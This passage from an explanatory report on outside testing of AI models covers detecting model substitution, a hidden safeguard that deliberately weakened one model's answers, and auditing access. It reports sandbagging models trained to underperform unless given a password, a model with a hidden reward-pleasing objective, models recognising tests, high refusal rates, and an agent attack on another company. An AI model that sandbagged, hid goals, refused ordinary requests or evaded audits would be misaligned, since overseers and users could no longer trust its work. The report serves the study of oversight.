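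A safety result for a model's original weights may not hold for the quantised ones, though quantisation may do little harm and isn't dishonest if the host discloses it. If the host replaces the model with a smaller one, a tester may publish results for the wrong model. The tester can't rely on the model field to reveal either change, because the host writes it.

Resellers of closed models create the same risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5, often to people who can't buy it directly. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and then audited three of them. Fingerprint tests identify a model from characteristic patterns in its replies, and about 46% of those in the audit failed to confirm the advertised model.

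Researchers who use these services may report a safety failure that belongs to some other model, or miss one that the advertised model has.

### Asking whether two sets of replies match

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed this problem as a statistical two-sample test in *Model Equality Testing*. A tester collects replies from the API and from a trusted reference, such as the original weights running on the tester's own computer, then tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source.

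Here is a simple version. A tester sends one prompt 100 times to each source and counts the replies that begin with "Certainly". The API gives 40 and the reference gives 20, a difference of 20 percentage points. To find out how often chance would produce a difference that large, the tester:

1. puts all 200 replies in one pile and removes the labels;
2. deals them at random into two groups of 100;
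3. records the difference between the groups;
4. repeats this thousands of times.

Only about 0.3% of these random deals would produce a difference of 20 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.3%. If the tester had decided beforehand to treat any p-value below 5% as a difference, the API would fail the test.

Counting one word wastes most of the information in the replies. Gao and colleagues instead used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole replies. Let k(a, b) measure the similarity of two replies, for example as the share of positions at which they have the same character. The statistic is

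average k(API, API) + average k(reference, reference) − 2 × average k(API, reference).

If the average similarity is 0.30 within the API's replies, 0.32 within the reference's and 0.27 between the two groups, the statistic is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.08. If both groups came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero. The tester can again shuffle the labels to see how often chance would produce 0.08 or more.

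The reference must use the same chat template, sampling settings and length limit as the API. Otherwise the test may detect a difference caused by the tester's own mistake. The test may also correctly find a difference when the host is using the right weights but a faulty template, like the one that made Kimi continue conversations as plain text.

### What the tests can detect

The tester chooses a test's false alarm rate, which is how often the test reports a difference when there is none. The test's power, or how often it detects a real difference, depends on the size of the change and the number of replies.

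| Work | What the tester compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), *Model Equality Testing* | Whole replies, with an average of 10 per prompt | Median power of 77.4% across various alterations |
| Cai and colleagues (2025), *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* | Several kinds of evidence, including text, benchmark scores and log-probabilities | Text-only methods struggle with subtle or occasional substitution |
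| Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | Each API reply's rank among replies from the reference | More power than earlier methods from the same number of requests |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025), *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Average log-probabilities for a single output token | Detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, about 1,000 times more cheaply than earlier methods |

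Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. With a false alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for one or two of these. The test doesn't show why a service's replies differed or whether they were worse.

A pass also does not rule out an alteration. A test with 77.4% power would miss one nearly a quarter of the time, and power was lower for some of the alterations.

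Another weakness is that a dishonest host could recognise an audit and send only those requests to the real model. Asking the same question 100 times makes an audit easy to spot, so Zhu and colleagues' method can use one API reply per prompt and draw the repeated samples from the reference model. It then ranks the API's reply among those samples. If the two models are the same, the reply should be equally likely to land at any rank, and the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

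Log-probabilities give the most sensitive results because they reveal small shifts in token probabilities that might never change a sampled word. They vary a little between identical requests, so Chauvin and colleagues average them. But many of the newest closed models don't return log-probabilities, so testers can't use the cheapest way to monitor an API on some of the models they most want to watch.

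Regular monitoring also raises the number of false alarms. A tester who runs one test a day with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month. Lowering the threshold for each test to 0.05 / 30, or about 0.17%, keeps the monthly chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but each test then needs more replies to detect a real change.

### Why occasional changes are hard to find

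A host can make detection much harder by substituting the model only some of the time. In the "Certainly" example, the reference used the word in 20% of replies and the substitute in 40%. If the host sends a tenth of requests to the substitute, the API's overall rate is 22%, and the tester has to detect a difference of 2 points instead of 20.

With a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, the number of replies needed from each source is roughly

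n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two rates. The difference is squared in the denominator, so a change that affects a tenth as many requests needs roughly 100 times as many replies.

| Share of requests changed | API's rate of "Certainly" | Replies needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | About 80 |
| 10% | 22% | About 6,500 |
| 1% | 20.2% | About 630,000 |
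| 0.03% | 20.006% | About 700 million |

The last row uses Anthropic's traffic estimate for the hidden safeguard. A tester who sent random traffic to Fable 5 and looked for a shift in the average would have had no realistic chance of detecting the safeguard.

A tester would need far fewer requests just to encounter the safeguard. By the same formula as for rare behaviours, about 10,000 random requests would give a 95% chance of at least one affected answer. That might be enough if the altered answer were unmistakable, such as a paragraph of nonsense. But Anthropic intended Fable 5 to remain helpful but less effective, so the tester would probably have one slightly disappointing answer among 10,000 and no reason to pick it out.

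A tester who guesses the subject needs far fewer replies. Suppose the tester sends only questions about training infrastructure and the safeguard affects all of them. If its effect is as large as in the first row of the table, 80 replies from each source would be enough. Anthropic had named the subject in the system card, so testers knew what to ask about, but they didn't have a second source.

### Finding an unaltered copy

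Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model's published weights as the reference. A closed model's weights are not public, and every available substitute for them is incomplete.

| Reference | What the comparison can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's saved replies from last month | A change since last month | Anything present from the start |
| Replies to a different account | Different treatment of the two accounts | Anything that affects both |
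| The same model from another cloud company | A difference between the two services | Anything they share |
| The same weights without the safeguard | The safeguard's effect | Very little, but outsiders rarely have access |

Saving replies is the easiest of these methods, and testers should keep some for every model they study. It wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, though, because the safeguard was there on launch day and no earlier replies existed. One commenter on the essay predicted that well-resourced foreign groups would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers. Another doubted it because those groups had never seen the model do this work at full strength.

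Even with a good reference, comparing benchmark scores can miss a large change. Anthropic tested Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% over 445 trials and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Opus 4.8 had taken over partway through 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. If Fable 5 also had 445 trials and the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.7 points or more about 11% of the time. A tester who saw only the two scores couldn't have been confident that anything had changed.

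Comparing the replies themselves would have been a more sensitive test, especially on the subject that triggered the safeguard, but only Anthropic and the partners it chose had access to Mythos 5.

Without a reference, a tester can look for an odd gap in a model's abilities. If Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on ordinary programming but lost to it on equally difficult programming for model training, the cause could be a hidden safeguard, or Fable 5 could just be worse at that kind of work. The tester could then rewrite the problem so that it no longer mentioned language models. A large improvement would suggest that the subject, not the difficulty, had lowered the model's performance, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a safeguard or the model's own training. To settle that, the provider would have to disclose what it did to the request, ideally with signed proof of which model and settings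 produced the answer.

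## What testers find with deeper access, and on what terms they get it

Only a few chosen partners could compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, and auditors disagree about how much such access matters. Testers with deeper access mostly did better in the published comparisons, but those comparisons are small. In one, a team that could examine the models' internals still misjudged most of the models.

### The argument over black-box audits

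Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The paper compares a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code. With white-box access, an auditor can read a model's weights, retrain it, and watch its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

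Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five of the limitations the paper attributes to black-box audits wrong, though she accepts three of them as true and denies only that they matter.

| Limitation, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter | She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated real people |
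| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately | True, but an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding the cause is someone else's job |
| Results can mislead, for example when a system passes a discrimination test despite biased reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based on inputs and outputs are often unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
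| Results give little help with fixing a failure | True, but an auditor paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil audits systems that already make decisions about people, to check whether a group such as black patients is getting worse treatment. The company supplies records of past decisions, sometimes because a regulator insists. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, are mainly concerned with large general-purpose models, including unreleased ones that have no record of public use. The auditor of these models also wants to know about failures that haven't happened.

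O'Neil's records are also much more than a chat API provides. The equivalent for ChatGPT would be OpenAI's logs of real conversations. Such logs would be particularly valuable now that models often suspect they are being tested, because they show what a model did when nobody was testing it. Her argument therefore supports audits that use a lot of company data, but does little to support testing with only an API key.

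*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that some audits need more. One reason it gives is that black-box results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the same system that people use, and an API and an app can give quite different results.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

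The 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared levels of access directly. The audited model had a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. Reward models are the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

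This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team was limited to the API. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. Searching training documents for something odd requires no knowledge of a model's internals.

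The same model revealed some of the hidden information when it generated the user's turn, so the result does not show that testers need the weights to find a hidden objective.

### Finding models that underperform on purpose

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities. A "red team" prepared five models, and a "blue team" of three or four people had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

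In the main game, the red team trained two of the five models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that a model had the hidden ability. For a model to qualify, the password had to raise its score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points, and the gain had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. Suppose a model gets 15 questions right only with the password and 5 right only without it. The gain is 10 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. With 30 and 20, the gain would still be 10 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time, so the model wouldn't qualify.

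The other three models weren't sandbagging, but the red team could give them odd habits to attract suspicion, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

| Stage | Time for the blue team | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game with simpler models | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Mostly worked, but missed one of two sandbagging models |
| Main game, phase one | 160 person-hours | The same, plus probes that look for signs of deception in activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
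| Main game, phase two | 80 more person-hours | The same, plus further training of the models | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

In phase one, the blue team missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three models that were not sandbagging. It would have matched its phase-two score by accusing all five models without testing any of them.

The black-box methods failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, which made their mistakes look natural. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also gave false alarms on models with distracting habits. The blue team therefore had no dependable way to tell the correct result from the false alarms.

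Training was the most effective method. Every sandbagging model performed at its full ability after the blue team trained it on a single correct answer from the test it was failing. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on examples from other tests, where the models weren't sandbagging, didn't work.

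A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is could use this method without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Even with complete access, an auditor would still have trouble determining whether a model is deceptive.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that decide for themselves to underperform. On the other hand, the red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models could underperform without planning it in their reasoning traces, where an auditor might have seen it. The games involved ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often any method works.

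### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Both companies used APIs and relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the filters wouldn't interrupt the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in its tests for invented facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 did better than its own Claude Opus 4 on many of its misbehaviour tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

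If a filter had been in place, it could have caused some of the refusals in a 70% refusal rate. Relaxing the filters made it more likely that the refusals came from Claude itself. But neither company published matching results with the ordinary filters on, so the exercise doesn't show how much difference the extra access made.

The companies said the results weren't a strict ranking, because each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic also said its tests simulated high-stakes situations, often in long conversations, and didn't represent ordinary use. Anthropic's reason for sharing such tests was that there are too many possible scenarios for one research team to explore, which is an argument for having more testers, whatever access they get.

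### Three levels of access

"Black-box" can describe very different arrangements. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on testers' access to the model, the information they get about it, and the time they have. The table compares these levels with what any customer gets.

| | Ordinary chat API | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The released model with its filters on | Versions from earlier in training, a helpful-only model, raw reasoning traces, and the ability to turn classifiers off | Fine-tuning without filters, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, and the classifiers' responses | Activations, gradients, full control of fine-tuning, and direct access to the classifiers |
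| Information | Public documents | The system prompt, the model's tools and permissions, topics in the training data, and a description of the safeguards | Sampling settings and details of the developer's test methods | A breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | Any time after release | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

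A helpful-only model is a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Gradients show how a small change to each weight would affect the output.

Charnock and colleagues class AL1 as black-box access, yet it would solve several of the problems that chat API testers face. With the classifier off, a tester could resend the requests that the classifier had blocked and measure the model's own rate of unsafe replies, instead of reporting a wide range for that rate. The tester would also see raw reasoning traces instead of summaries, which may omit any mention that the prompt could be a test.

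Testers can use the helpful-only model to find out whether a model is capable of something dangerous, but not how often the released version would do it when asked, because the two were trained differently.

The most successful method in the sandbagging games required fine-tuning, which is available only from AL2 up. The probes required activations, which are mostly an AL3 feature. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, though they could judge only from public information.

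Evaluators have often had much less time than even AL1 would give them. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Outside evaluators had one week for Claude Sonnet 4. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

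Giving testers more time can also delay a release, and a model may change so much in 20 business days that the version they test differs from the one released. Deeper access can partly compensate for a short testing period, because log-probabilities give precise results from fewer samples. But it can also take longer to use. In phase one of the sandbagging game, the blue team had four people for about a week and access to activations, and still misjudged four of the five models.

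### What the EU Code and AEF-1 ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it should handle their models' risks. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Both cover access, but they use different criteria to assess it.

| | EU Code of Practice | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | "appropriate" access | "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" |
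| How to judge it | By "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes" | By the claim the evaluator is testing |
| A way to weaken it | Companies all give little access, so best practice stays low | The evaluator tests a narrower claim |

The last row is an inference from the wording. Under AEF-1, an evaluator could justify using an ordinary chat API to measure how often a model refuses a fixed list of requests, but would need far more access to conclude that the model wasn't hiding any abilities. AEF-1 works well if readers notice which claim the evaluator tested.

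The Code is more definite on some points. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it says that outside evaluators who monitor a model after release should get its reasoning traces and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators need similar access before release. In their reading of the Code, AL1 matches "best practice", AL2 "the state of the art" and AL3 "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that others may read it differently.

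### Why some evaluators want to work inside the company

Even AL3 access is mostly access to the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also need to see how a company trains and uses its models. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The problem arose long before there was a final model, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it.

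Apollo Research gives three reasons. First, developers use new models internally before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that period, for example by corrupting its successor's training. Second, many risks depend partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In an earlier article, Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in them.

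The first two reasons are strong, because testers can't learn through a chat API whether a company's monitors were switched on. White-box access is less certain to address the third, given how the probes performed in the sandbagging games. Records of internal use may help more because, like O'Neil's historical data, they show what a model did in ordinary work.

Apollo stood to benefit from the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. OpenAI says it has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. But its examples from GPT-5, such as tests of deception, hacking and laboratory planning, all concern the model itself.

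From February to March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

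### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

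| Organisation | What it will examine | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire, which studies the internals of models | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals, with OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience |
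| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Model versions from during the run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks with a few models, raw reasoning traces, and selected tests and transcripts |

This is far more than a chat API offers. Transluce, for example, can check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, while other outsiders can't see most of those tests. Goodfire's work may be the kind of white-box study of a closed model that Charnock and colleagues couldn't find in January. But Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

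All of this access has limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is "not comparable" to what an employee gets. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce isn't taking payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks.

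### What the evaluators can publish

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on results about internal models is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce could find that a released model behaves well and an internal one doesn't, and the public would learn only about the released model.

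Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. When OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

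Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits "meta-transparency". Such explanations let readers tell whether testers looked and found nothing or couldn't look. But readers still can't assess evidence that OpenAI has removed.

### A dispute about how much Apollo can see

Critics immediately said that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem.

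OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access that OpenAI had intended to give, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards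 for a credible embedded evaluation.

The two companies were still negotiating, and Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might give more access later. But in its published list for the first stage, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models", in the plural. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo was getting less than OpenAI had announced.

The scope matters because Apollo is supposed to check claims including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers and that models haven't tried to do so during internal use. One bad example from one part of one training run could disprove the first claim, but finding none there would be little evidence about the rest of training and no direct evidence about internal use. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims".

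### How independent the evaluators are

An evaluator can have excellent access and still have reasons to be lenient. AEF-1, the standard Transluce will use to report the conditions it worked under, therefore includes rules on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these rules have large gaps.

The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can answer no. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but no specific question on the checklist covers them. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

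Another gap is that evaluators can have financial ties to competitors of the company they evaluate. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now evaluates OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Future access may be the hardest problem, because a developer can choose not to invite a critical evaluator back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, so Transluce may have to finish its first report while negotiating the broader assessment. Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure to soften criticism, since an evaluation organisation needs access above all. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help with job offers but not with the need for future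 access.

Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have worked for a leading AI company. Excluding everyone who has would leave very few evaluators, but requiring them to disclose several years of employment, consulting and talks about possible jobs would be a small burden.

### Security and staff time

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers will learn how to defeat its safeguards, and a leak could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work with several developers could carry technical knowledge from one to another. This could plausibly happen, since METR has studied the internal models of four competing developers.

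Many evaluations can avoid the greatest risk, that someone copies the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. Other safeguards include temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and work on the developer's premises. Some of OpenAI's restrictions, such as on-site equipment and security checks on staff, are similar safeguards. Security alone seems a weaker justification for limiting Apollo to one part of one model's training.

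Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can examine sensitive material and publish only their conclusion, which would support a developer's claims without revealing its secrets. But readers couldn't check the evidence and would have to trust the evaluator, so gaps in the rules on evaluators' independence would matter more.

Giving testers access also takes the developer's employees time. Six testers working full-time for four months would put in roughly 4,000 hours, and OpenAI's researchers would have to explain unfamiliar systems to them throughout. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use common standards so that they don't have to negotiate every agreement from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outside assessments can't replace internal ones because a company's own teams know its systems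 best. This is probably true, but familiarity can also lead those teams to overlook things.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. If the developer sees them, the test loses much of its value, because the developer may train its next model on them. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue that any arrangement has to protect both sides' private information. Testers reveal their questions whenever they send them through a provider's API, and working on OpenAI's own computers doesn't solve that problem.

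## How the request and response format could be redesigned

Few testers will work inside an AI company, but providers could help many more of them by changing the API. Providers could safely tell every customer more about how they produced each reply. Features such as raw reasoning traces would also help people copy or misuse a model, so providers would have to limit those to vetted evaluators.

### A fuller record of each reply

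Suppose a tester asks a fictional provider, Acme, for its largest model. Acme removes an old piece of reasoning from the conversation and sends the request to a smaller model, and a classifier then cuts off the reply. The table shows a record that would include all of this.

| What the record reports | Sample value | Does a field exist today? | Could Open Responses carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version that answered | acme-small-2026-10-14, 8-bit weights | Yes for the name, in `model`, but not for the number of bits | Yes, in `model` plus an extra field |
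| Component that ended the reply | Output classifier | Partly, in Anthropic's `stop_reason` | Partly, in `incomplete_details` or `error` |
| Policy category | cyber | Yes, in Anthropic's `stop_details.category` | Only in an extra field |
| Alterations to the input | Removed the reasoning from turn 3 | For reasoning only, in Anthropic's `input_transformations` | Only in an extra field |
| Template version | template-14 | Not in OpenAI's or Anthropic's sample replies | Only in an extra field |
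| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, top-p 0.99 | Yes, in replies that follow Open Responses | Yes, in `temperature` and `top_p` |

Researchers have wanted parts of this record for years. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended clear and accurate version labels. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) suggested that providers report exact model versions, including any quantisation.

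The reply schema in Open Responses (2026) covers about half of the record. A provider could add the rest without anyone's permission, because Open Responses allows optional extra fields and new item types that begin with the provider's name. One of its examples, "acme:telemetry_chunk", reports how long a step took and whether the answer came from a cache. Programs that don't recognise an addition can ignore it. But Open Responses advises against relying on such additions across providers, so testers who compare models would need the fields in the shared core. The project's steering committee considers features for the core once leading providers have widely adopted them.

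The record should also distinguish "nothing happened" from "not disclosed". Anthropic leaves the policy category empty both when no classifier stopped the reply and when the stop doesn't fit a named category. If Acme left the alterations field empty, a tester wouldn't know whether Acme had changed nothing or had chosen not to report a change. It would be better to require "none" or "not disclosed" instead of an empty field.

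Under that rule, Anthropic couldn't have hidden Fable 5's original safeguard by leaving a field blank. It would have had to return a false "none" or write "not disclosed". If "not disclosed" had appeared only on the weakened replies, it would have revealed the safeguard, so Anthropic would have had to put it on every reply.

Reports like this should also be on by default. When switching a conversation to Claude Opus 5.5 drops its earlier reasoning, Anthropic reports the loss only if the customer has sent a special header. Anthropic can also leave out reasoning that came from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. The request still succeeds, so a laboratory that continued a suspended colleague's transcript could be testing a model that is missing some of its earlier reasoning.

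Under Open Responses, if a customer sets `truncation` to "disabled" and the conversation is too long, the server has to return an error instead of dropping the oldest messages. Providers could also return an error for settings they don't support, so that a tester who asked for an unsupported random seed would find out at once.

### Research APIs, from 2023 to now

The idea of a special interface for researchers predates most of the restrictions it would now have to undo. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed that AI companies build "research APIs". Their proposal draws on structured access, which means giving people controlled use of a model while preventing them from misusing or copying it.

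Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. The alignment papers in the review all studied open or private models, none of them through an API. Evaluation papers needed much less access, and many required only automated sampling.

The proposed API would add five things to ordinary sampling:

- information about the model, including which version is answering;
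- log-probabilities and a choice of sampling methods;
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out;
- fine-tuning;
- families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size.

The proposal left out access to weights and activations because they are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. Researchers would get only the access their project required, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified.

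Bucknall and Trager could assume that researchers had ordinary sampling access. Since then, customers have lost the ability to prefill responses and set the temperature on many leading models, and providers have begun to hide reasoning and lock conversation history. A research API designed today would have to restore some of the access that every customer had in 2023.

Later proposals dealt more with who should run such a system and how to secure it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Bucknall and Trager did their work, told the US government that a research API should have tiers based on trust, according to NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*. Mozilla recommended a programme with independent mediation. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred evaluators to work on the company's premises but considered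 this unfeasible at the time, so they examined how to protect remote evaluations. They also suggested that national authorities accredit the evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues then sorted the options into their three access levels. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, covers the security risks of outside access to closed models but excludes access by regulators.

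Access still depends on what each company agrees to. Commenters in a 2026 online discussion, *Model access for third-parties*, report that OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, but that Apollo Research couldn't get Fable without its classifiers for AI research.

### What vetted evaluators would get

| Feature | What the evaluator would send | Test it would restore |
|---|---|---|
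| Sampling from any role | A conversation, the role that writes next and, if wanted, its opening words | Having the model write the user's turn, or finish "My secret is:", to look for concealed knowledge |
| Scoring supplied text | A conversation and a finished answer | Estimating the probability of an answer too rare to sample |
| Raw reasoning traces | A request for the full trace | Checking whether a model mentioned being tested before it behaved well |
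| Editable history | A conversation with one earlier fact changed | Finding out whether that fact caused the misbehaviour |
| Filters that report without blocking | A setting that lets every reply through | Measuring the model's own rate of unsafe replies |
| Fixed model versions | One version number for the weights, template and filters together | Repeating a test months later |
| Accounts exempt from automatic suspension | Requests from a registered test account | Sending thousands of similar harmful requests |

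Sampling from another role requires little new software. To let evaluators do this, the server could end the chat template with the user's marker instead of the assistant's. The evaluator would also need to choose whether the model reasons before it writes.

The server could score a supplied answer by returning a single number, its total log-probability. In the earlier example, the total for the five tokens was −9.21. Rounding this to −9.2 would change the estimated probability by only about 1%. A competitor would learn far less from this number than from a list of probabilities for every token. With a reasoning model, the server could average over the reasoning traces itself, so the evaluator wouldn't have to see them.

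Evaluators with access to raw traces could check how much the summaries leave out. For example, they could count remarks such as "this may be a test" in both the traces and the summaries. Publishing only the counts would protect the provider's reasoning data and still help testers who see only summaries.

Anthropic exempted older accounts from the history check on Claude Opus 5.5, so it can evidently run some of its models with editable history. It could extend the exemption to evaluators' accounts.

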